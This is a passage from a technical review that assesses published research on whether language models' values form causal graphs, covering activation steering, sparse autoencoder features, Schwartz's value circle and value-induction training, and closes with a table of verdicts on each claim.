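The experiments are therefore weak evidence for a large null space. In any case, a null-space component would not affect a value graph. If v and v + v₀ produce the same outputs, they produce the same 17 value scores, so their columns in R are identical. The ambiguity matters for the claim that v is the model's own representation of understanding, but it doesn't affect measurements of how steering with v changes the scores.

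Mixing values is harmful because it changes D. Two vectors that target understanding can have the same effect on it but different effects on empathy, and a researcher who measures only understanding will miss the difference. For example, Han and colleagues' intrinsic and prompted vectors both raise the value they target, but they point in only partly similar directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath's additions barely changed the target trait but could have changed other traits, which comparing target scores would not reveal.

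### Edits much larger than natural changes

Even an edit that affects only one value may push the model into a state it never enters without steering. Shih, Winnicki and Darve's *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether successful steering recreates the activations a model produces when it performs a task normally.

They tested two tasks, translating English to Spanish in a Llama model and changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model. Each prompt contained ten examples of the task. They hid the task from the model by shuffling the answers among the examples, then tried to restore the correct answer by editing the activations at the prompt's last token. As a reference, they replaced the activations at a chosen layer and every later layer with those from the unshuffled prompt. The table shows each edit's gain as a share of the reference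 gain, where gain is the increase in the model's preference for the correct answer over an alternative.

| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activations at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled down to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and unshuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. In these cases, steering clearly worked by some means other than recreating the normal activations at that layer. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the intended one. Two of them were built from the same task and one from a different task. In Llama, none of the alternatives worked nearly as well as the intended vector.

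Kang and colleagues multiplied SAE features by 100, which raises a similar concern. This factor scales a feature's existing activity, so it isn't directly comparable to 77 and 26, which give the length of an added vector relative to a natural change. Suppose a feature normally ranges from 0 to 5 and has an activity of 0.5 at the words "your values". The edit would raise it to 50, ten times its normal maximum. Whether the real edits went that far depends on each feature's normal range.

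If the steering edits produced extreme activations, T may differ between the steered model and the model in normal use. Later layers might respond to such activations in ways unrelated to how the values are usually connected. The steered models' answers stayed coherent, but an unusual internal state can still produce coherent answers.

Kang and colleagues could test this by also multiplying each feature by 2, 5, 10 and 30. If the effects are linear, the ratio of the change in empathy to the change in understanding should be the same at every strength. If the ratio changes, the results at 100 do not carry over to smaller edits. A constant ratio would not distinguish T from D, because both predict it. Equally large edits in unrelated directions would also help, because Qwen's response to other vectors shows that a large edit can have the expected effect without being specific.

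### An edited state that the model uses

Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that did change a state the model computes with. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activations at the token that recorded this bit to represent the opposite value, without changing the written text.

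The researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, to test whether the edit had changed the state or only pushed the model towards a particular answer. The model's answer changed with the next move, as it should if the edit changed the state. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind elsewhere in the activations. The researchers found the same pattern in Mistral-7B, but only after training the models to write down the intermediate states. Models trained only on final answers did not use the edited bit.

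The same study shows that success on the target doesn't establish that an edit is precise. A conventional steering vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases under the first set of rules, not far below the 80% for the more precise edit. But at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activations that the precise edit used.

A similar test for understanding would check whether the effect of an edit depends sensibly on the question. The edit should make the model say yes to "Should I try to see why a friend let me down?" and no to "Should I hold a grudge against a friend?" That result would rule out an edit that simply pushes the model towards yes. It would be harder to test whether the model derives empathy from understanding, because nobody knows the rule that connects them, and the experiment is supposed to discover it. In the game, the researchers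 knew the rules and could calculate what should follow from the edited state.

### When separate concepts can be recovered

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, under some conditions, can provably find vectors that each change a single concept. The method trains an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of paired texts. The texts in each pair differ in several concepts but not all, and the method doesn't need labels for which ones changed.

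The method assumes that activations represent concepts linearly. Without further assumptions, it recovers only a mixture of the concepts that vary. To separate them, it looks for the description that uses the fewest changes per pair on average. Suppose half the pairs differ only in understanding and the other half only in empathy. If the two variables are understanding and empathy, each pair contains one change. If the sum of the two replaces understanding as a variable, a pair that differs only in understanding still contains one change, but a pair that differs only in empathy contains two, because both the sum and empathy change. The average rises to 1.5, so the method selects the original concepts.

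This works only if, for any two concepts, the data include pairs in which the first changes and the second does not, and pairs in which the reverse happens. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Joshi and colleagues prove that the method then recovers all the varying concepts, up to order and scale. With 17 values, as many as 16 could change in every pair, as long as each value stayed fixed in some pairs.

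The advantage was largest for concepts that were correlated in the data. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, the method scored 0.90 on a simple dataset with correlated concepts, while ordinary sparse autoencoders scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The gap was usually smaller on more realistic texts. For refusals, for example, the method scored 0.62 and the autoencoders scored between 0.57 and 0.61. Joshi and colleagues describe their experiments as a check on the theory and do not claim that the method is always better.

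A causal effect of one value on another could violate the condition. Suppose a model's leaning towards empathy comes partly from its leaning towards understanding. Empathy will normally change whenever understanding does, so there may be no pairs in which understanding changes alone. The method could then return a vector for understanding that also contains the resulting change in empathy. Steering with this vector would directly change both values, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve.

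Joshi and colleagues worked mainly with the final layer, where the assumption of linearity has the best theoretical support. But after an edit there, no later layers remain in which understanding could affect empathy before the model chooses its next token. An experiment on the value graph would therefore need edits at an earlier layer that each change only one value directly.

### Which edits count as interventions

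When researchers can't prove that an edit is clean and judge it by its results instead, a causal claim can become impossible to test. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows this in its opening dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that intervening on B will leave A unchanged. Omar tries to intervene on B, and A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until the results match her prediction, and she then declares that she was right.

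A defender of a value graph can explain away any unexpected change in the same way. If only edits that agree with the graph count as interventions, no experiment can refute the graph. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every causal model that fits the observational data is valid. The chain and the fork would both be valid, even though they make opposite predictions about steering.

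They also show that the circularity is hard to avoid, because it follows from four rules that each sound reasonable:

1. An action counts as an intervention if it produces exactly the results the model predicts for that intervention.
2. An action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
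4. An action does not count as an intervention if it creates dependencies that the graph rules out.

To make a model testable, researchers have to give up at least one of these rules. One option is to assume that every action directly changes only one variable. Under that assumption, if steering understanding raises empathy, any graph in which understanding has no effect on empathy is wrong. But if the edit directly changed both values, the researchers would reject a correct graph.

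Defining the values to fit the edits causes a similar problem. Suppose a researcher defines understanding as whatever the first edit directly changes, and empathy as whatever the second directly changes. Both edits are then clean by definition, so T equals R whatever the results. The researcher would draw a positive arrow if empathy rose by 0.5 and a negative one if it fell by 0.5, so no result from those two edits could be evidence against the graph.

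The claim becomes testable if the researcher fixes the definitions and the list of acceptable edits before predicting the effects of a new edit. If understanding raises empathy by 0.5 per unit, a new clean edit that raises understanding by 2 should raise empathy by 1. If empathy rises by only 0.2, either one of the edits is not clean or "understanding" does not name a single thing. Agreement between prediction and result is more convincing when the edits come from different methods and texts, because edits made in the same way might all change empathy directly, in the same proportion to understanding.

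Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with total cholesterol, the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. In their simplified model, each unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Raising total cholesterol can raise or lower the score, depending on which type changes, so total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease.

A value score may have the same defect. The understanding score in *ValueBench*, for example, combines insight into people with forgiveness. An edit that makes a model better at explaining people's behaviour may affect empathy differently from one that makes it more forgiving, even if both raise the understanding score by the same amount. The arrow from understanding to empathy would then have a different strength for each edit, even though neither edit changed empathy directly.

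## Which published claims about relations among values survive

Researchers who report that achievement and empathy are related may mean that the two scores tend to change together, that an edit changes both scores, or that achievement affects empathy. A correlation can support the first claim, and comparing runs with and without the edit can support the second. The third also needs evidence that the edit affected empathy only through achievement. Most published results support one of the two weaker claims.

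### Is there a causal graph among the values?

Kang and colleagues claim that a latent causal graph underlies a model's values. This is plausible in a loose sense, because a model computes each answer from earlier internal states, and a state that promotes achievement could well affect one that promotes empathy. But an engineer needs to know which value affects which, and there is little reason to trust the arrows from the PC algorithm, because the role prompts and activation edits are common causes of the scores and the data included neither.

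The test on new roles and questions does not make up for this, because an arrow and its reverse get different scores only when one of the two values changes more often than the other.

Kang and colleagues do not report two controls that would test whether the arrows in their graphs matter. The first is to reverse all the arrows and repeat the test. The second is to use a graph without arrows, which predicts that when one value changes, the values most strongly correlated with it will change too. For a fair comparison, that graph must make as many predictions for each value as the learned one. If either control did as well as the learned graph, the arrows would have added nothing to the correlations.

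The test also counts any difference between two scores as a change. Suppose a model answers every question about a value favourably in the baseline role, and each answer has a 10% chance of switching in another role for reasons unrelated to the value. A value with 6 questions then changes in 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of roles, and a value with 18 questions changes in 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. In the real test, values that should have stayed the same according to the learned graphs changed between 46% and 56% of the time. A graph whose arrows pointed to the values with the most questions could do well even if every change were noise. Counting only changes larger than those caused by rewording a role prompt would remove much of this problem.

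The causal graph is therefore still a hypothesis. Nothing in the results requires more than an association between the scores.

### Do models' values differ in structure from people's?

Kang and colleagues treat GPT-4o's graph as common human knowledge of values, and the evidence for a difference is that this graph predicted side effects worse than the learned graphs did. One node in GPT-4o's graph is anxiety disorder, a clinical condition that Schwartz's theory does not cover, and the prompt supplied a sample arrow from anxiety disorder to uncertainty avoidance. The prompt also asked for as many relevant relationships as possible, which encourages doubtful arrows.

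The poor predictions show that GPT-4o guessed badly about two other language models. They would show a difference between models and people only if the same graph correctly predicted how people's values change, and nobody has tested that.

Other researchers have measured people's values directly. *Value Faces* (2026) reports that correlations between the values people expressed in conversations fell steadily with distance on Schwartz's circle, from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposite ones. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues gave people and models the same task of sorting 140 moral statements into nine columns of fixed sizes. This allows a direct comparison, although the fixed sizes would cause the same problem for the PC algorithm as other forced choices.

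Kang and colleagues studied two small models, so even a real difference might be limited to small models. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, found that correlations between values were more alike in large models from different families than in small models from the same family. The second claim by Kang and colleagues is therefore best regarded as untested.

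### Can the graph predict or reduce side effects?

The better-supported half of Kang and colleagues' third claim survives as an association. The learned graphs predicted side effects better than chance in roles and questions that the algorithm had not seen. The association should hold for further edits of the same kind, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for a more precise edit that changes achievement alone.

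The claim that the graph helps to reduce side effects has no direct support. The figures for unexpected changes under the learned graph and GPT-4o's graph come from the same answers, and differ only because the graphs count different changes as unexpected. With role prompts in Gemma, for example, the figure is 0.56 for the learned graph and 0.60 for GPT-4o's, but the lower figure does not mean that fewer values changed. Showing a reduction would require comparing the results of edits chosen with the graph to those of edits chosen without it.

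An engineer may not need the graph. Kang and colleagues also recorded how often each SAE feature raised, lowered or did not change each value. With this table, an engineer could look up a feature's side effects without assuming anything about how the values are connected.

The reported agreement between training and test data is weaker support for such a table than it seems, because the similarity measure includes roles in which nothing changed. Suppose a feature raises empathy in 20% of the training roles, lowers it in 5% and leaves it unchanged in 75%. In the test roles, it raises empathy in 5%, lowers it in 20% and again leaves it unchanged in 75%. The cosine similarity is still 0.96. Leaving out the unchanged roles would reduce it to 0.47, which is a much better guide to whether the engineer can rely on the feature.

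### Are SAE features more precise than role prompts?

The average SAE feature changed fewer values than the average role prompt. But the SAE average may include features that changed almost nothing, which are useless for steering.

The frequencies from the test on new roles give a better comparison because they cover only edits that changed a chosen value. When an SAE feature changed the chosen value in Gemma, the other values changed between 51% and 57% of the time, or about eight or nine of the remaining 16. Role prompts in Gemma changed about nine to eleven. In Llama, SAE features changed about seven to twelve, and role prompts changed about eight or nine. These rough estimates suggest that SAE features had only a small advantage in Gemma and no clear one in Llama.

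Kang and colleagues also claim that SAE features directly affect fewer values than role prompts do. Counting changed scores cannot establish this, because a score may have changed indirectly. A fair test of precision would use a feature and a role prompt that raise the achievement score by the same amount, and compare how much each changes the other 16 scores.

### Do steering vectors follow Schwartz's circle?

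*Steering Geometry*, by Abootorabi and colleagues, provides better evidence about human-like structure because it compares models with Schwartz's theory directly. Its dataset has 26,428 samples covering Schwartz's 19 refined values plus objectivity. Each sample contains a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer meant to be neutral towards it. ValueBench supplied 911 samples, and the rest come from a collection of 9,324 arguments on political, religious and other topics, which crowdworkers had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote the other answer.

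For each value, Abootorabi and colleagues took 200 samples and made a steering vector. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, then measured the cosine similarity of every pair. If the values are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are 18° apart, and two values k steps apart should have a similarity of

cos(k × 18°).

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual similarities, and how much each method increased the share of questions on which the model chose the answer expressing the target value.

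| Method | Match to circle, Qwen3.5-9B base | Match to circle, Qwen3.5-9B instruction-tuned | Match to circle, Llama3.1-8B base | Gain on target, Qwen base (points) | Gain on target, Llama base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (raw activations) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
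| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

SAS, CAA, SphericalSteer and ODESteer matched the circle, but BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer did not. The first four start from the differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer. CAA averages those differences, and SAS does something similar with SAE features. The other three look for a change that makes the model more likely to give the desired answer, whether or not the change resembles the model's usual way of representing the value.

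A rank correlation of 0.51 means that many pairs of values don't fit the order predicted by the circle, but human data don't fit it perfectly either. In *Value Faces*, the rank correlation between two values' distance on the circle and their correlation in people's conversations was −0.54. The studies measured different things, so this comparison is only a rough guide to what counts as a good match.

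Instruction tuning weakened the match for every method in the one model tested. The match was closer in larger models. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one, and from 0.13 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to 0.41 in the 12-billion-parameter one.

The labels on the arguments may explain part of the match. The 9,324 arguments produced 25,517 samples, almost three each, so the same text often represented several values. If crowdworkers often labeled the same argument with both benevolence and universalism, the two vectors would be similar even if the model did not connect the values. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by preferring arguments with a single label, although only about half of the resulting samples had a single label. In the Qwen base model, the correlation fell from 0.51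 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. It also fell for raw activations, from 0.22 to 0.12, so selecting different texts may explain some of the drop.

The match held with a new sample of arguments and completely reworded questions and answers. BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer used the same samples but did not reproduce the circle, so shared texts alone do not guarantee a match. Still, Pellert and colleagues recovered much of the circle from the wording of a questionnaire, so the vectors may be arranged this way because the model has learned what the words for values mean.

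Abootorabi and colleagues found human-like structure where Kang and colleagues found a difference, partly because one study used Schwartz's circle as its reference and the other used GPT-4o's guesses. Kang and colleagues also used small, instruction-tuned models, in which the circle probably appears only weakly. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the match to the circle was too weak to distinguish from chance even before instruction tuning.

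### What happened when researchers steered 20 values in turn

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered a model towards each value and tested it on each of the others. This gave a 20 × 20 table with 380 entries off the diagonal. Each entry is the change in the share of questions on which the model chose the answer expressing the tested value.

Some vectors affect almost everything, and some values are easy to shift. To remove these differences, the researchers subtracted the average of each row and each column. Suppose steering towards achievement raises benevolence by 2 points. If achievement's vector raises the other values by 6 points on average, benevolence rises by 5 points on average whichever value is steered, and the average of the whole table is 4, the usual calculation gives

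2 − 6 − 5 + 4 = −5.

The average of the whole table is added back because subtracting the row and column averages removes it twice. Benevolence rose, but its centred entry is negative because it rose less than expected from these averages. The centred table therefore supports the claim that steering favours compatible values over opposing ones. It does not show that the opposing scores fell, which would matter to an engineer worried about empathy.

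The researchers then multiplied each centred entry by the two values' predicted similarity and averaged the results:

(1/380) · Σ centred effect · cos(k × 18°).

This number is positive when effects follow the circle. It was near zero for BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer and higher for the other methods. A simpler measure is the rank correlation between closeness on the circle and average effect. In Qwen, this correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 for the methods that start from activation differences and from 0.08 to 0.20 for the others. In Llama, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 for the first group and was below zero for the second.

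Stronger steering could explain some of the contrast in Llama, where SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer shifted their targets two to three times as much as the other methods. But ODESteer gained only 6.6 points on its targets, about the same as BiPO and COLD-Steer, and its side effects still followed the circle while theirs did not. That comparison is good evidence that edits with similar effects on their targets can affect other values differently. The individual entries are less reliable because the data split left only about 20 test questions per value, so one changed answer moves an entry by about 5 points.

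The table contains information about direction, since the effect of achievement's vector on benevolence can differ from the effect of benevolence's vector on achievement. But the researchers' measures weight both entries equally, because the distance between the two values on the circle is the same for both. Even a large difference between the entries would not identify a causal arrow without evidence that each vector directly changed only its own value.

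*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect with vectors built from a different theory of morality. Steering with these vectors was expected to move the Schwartz scores for universalism and benevolence one way and those for tradition and conformity the other. Two more scores cover broader groupings that include these values, so they add little independent evidence. Across 14 models, the six scores moved as predicted in 76% of the 84 cases, and each score did so in 10 or 11 models. If the direction were random, a score would move as predicted in at least 10 models about 9% of the time, and in at least 11 about 3% of the time. The pattern is encouraging, but it concerns the effects of particular edits, as do the trade-offs that Kim and colleagues found when one prompt targeted two opposed values.

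### Training a model to express one value

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to change 15 values, including empathy, honesty, creativity and deception, by training eight open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families. They define a value as a trait that shows in a model's text, so they did not use a questionnaire.

The training data came from public datasets that pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. A Mistral model listed the values in each answer. For each target value, Arora and colleagues kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it, and trained the model to prefer that answer. They also tried a system prompt with an instruction to express the value. The models then wrote responses to 6,360 prompts about political issues, and the same Mistral model listed the values in them. The table shows how often the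 target value appeared.

| Models | No change | System prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3 models) | 1.4–1.9% | 1.2–1.9% | 5.4–10.5% | 18.7–27.4% |
| Tuned on example answers only (2 models) | 2.8–3.0% | 25.5–33.8% | 4.1% | 30.9–38.2% |
| Fully instruction-tuned (3 models) | 2.7–2.8% | 16.2–53.8% | 3.9–4.5% | 21.5–56.4% |

In the tuned models, most of the effect came from the system prompt. Training alone had little effect, so when other values appeared in models given both training and the prompt, the prompt was probably the main cause.

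With both methods combined, many of the values that appeared with the target were close to it in meaning. Creativity appeared with innovation, justice with fairness and equality, honesty with transparency, and empathy with understanding and compassion. In some cases, though, the values that appeared were contrary to the target. For example, when the researchers tried to induce deception in the tuned models, the most common values were transparency, accountability and understanding, and deception was not among the top five.

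These lists rank values by how common they were, not by how much they rose. Empathy was in the top five for 12 of the 14 other target values in the base models and for 8 of the 14 in the tuned ones. Empathy is common in chatbot answers anyway, so these rankings don't show that humour, discretion and curiosity all cause it.

Comparisons with the unmodified models give clearer evidence of change. Responses showed more empathy towards users and more validation of their views whichever value Arora and colleagues induced, and models claimed to have desires less often. Inducing empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more harmful requests. Inducing violence or deception made them refuse fewer, and inducing creativity reduced refusals even more. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so the training had not simply damaged the models.

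Overlapping values in the training data could explain many of these side effects. Stronger language models found about five of the 15 values in an average preferred answer. If, for example, understanding appears in 70% of the preferred answers in the empathy data but only 40% of the rejected ones, training for empathy also rewards understanding directly, and the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. The labels are another problem, because when three people checked a sample of preferred answers from the empathy data, at least one of them saw empathy in only 38% of the answers. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* describes a related problem in systems that train a separate model for each value and merge them. Because some values tend to occur together in the data, the separate models become similar,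 and adjusting the weight of one can change other values too.

Overlap in the data more plausibly explains the results for the base models, which responded to training, than for the tuned models, which responded mainly to the prompt. A prompt that asks for justice does not reward fairness the way biased training pairs can. Fairness may appear because the two words have similar meanings, or because the Mistral model tends to list them together. To test the role of the training data, Arora and colleagues could select pairs in which every value except the one being trained appears equally often in the preferred and rejected answers. Any side effects of training that remained would be harder to dismiss, but training could still have affected several values directly.

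### A causal model that researchers assumed

COUPLE (Guo et al., 2025) uses causal language for a different purpose. A language model rates, from 1 to 5, how important each value was to a given response. The method then replaces these ratings with the desired ones, and the language model writes a new response to match. In the method's causal model, values produce short statements of what matters in the situation, which shape the response.

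Guo and colleagues chose this structure in advance. Their labels for pairs of values, such as congruent or opposite, have no direction. The method also sets all the relevant values at once, and a run that changes security and universalism together cannot show whether security affects universalism.

COUPLE improves control. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average gap between the desired and actual ratings on a set of debate questions was 1.43, compared with 1.98 for the best alternative. Without the step that infers the values behind the original response, the gap rose to 1.87. This shows that the step helps, but doesn't test the assumed relations among values. Guo and colleagues could test those by shuffling the labels, so that some opposite values count as congruent, and checking whether control gets worse.

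### The verdicts

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption most at risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A latent causal graph underlies a model's values (Kang and colleagues) | PC algorithm applied to 2,525 rows of scores | No omitted common causes | Not established |
| The graph differs from the structure of human values (Kang and colleagues) | GPT-4o's graph predicted side effects less well | GPT-4o's graph represents human values | Untested |
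| The graph predicts side effects and helps to reduce them (Kang and colleagues) | Better-than-chance predictions for new roles and questions | Changes in scores reflect influence, not noise or shared causes | Prediction survives as an association; reduction untested |
| SAE features are more precise than role prompts (Kang and colleagues) | Fewer values changed per edit | The edits are equally strong | Not established |
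| Steering vectors follow Schwartz's circle (Abootorabi and colleagues) | Rank correlations of up to 0.51 | The match comes from the model, not from labels or wording | Survives as an association for some methods |
| Steering one value favours compatible values over opposing ones (Abootorabi and colleagues) | 380 centred effects per method | Each vector directly changes one value | Survives as an effect of certain edits; no arrows follow |
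| Steering moral foundations shifts Schwartz scores as expected (*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*) | 76% of 84 cases in the predicted direction | The vectors affect Schwartz values only through moral foundations | Survives as an effect of the edits |
| Inducing one value changes the expression of others (Arora and colleagues) | Prompting and training for 15 values in eight models | Training and prompts directly change only the target value | Survives as an effect of prompting and training |
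| Modelling relations among values improves control (Guo and colleagues) | Smaller gaps between desired and actual ratings | The assumed relations are correct | The method works; its causal structure is untested |
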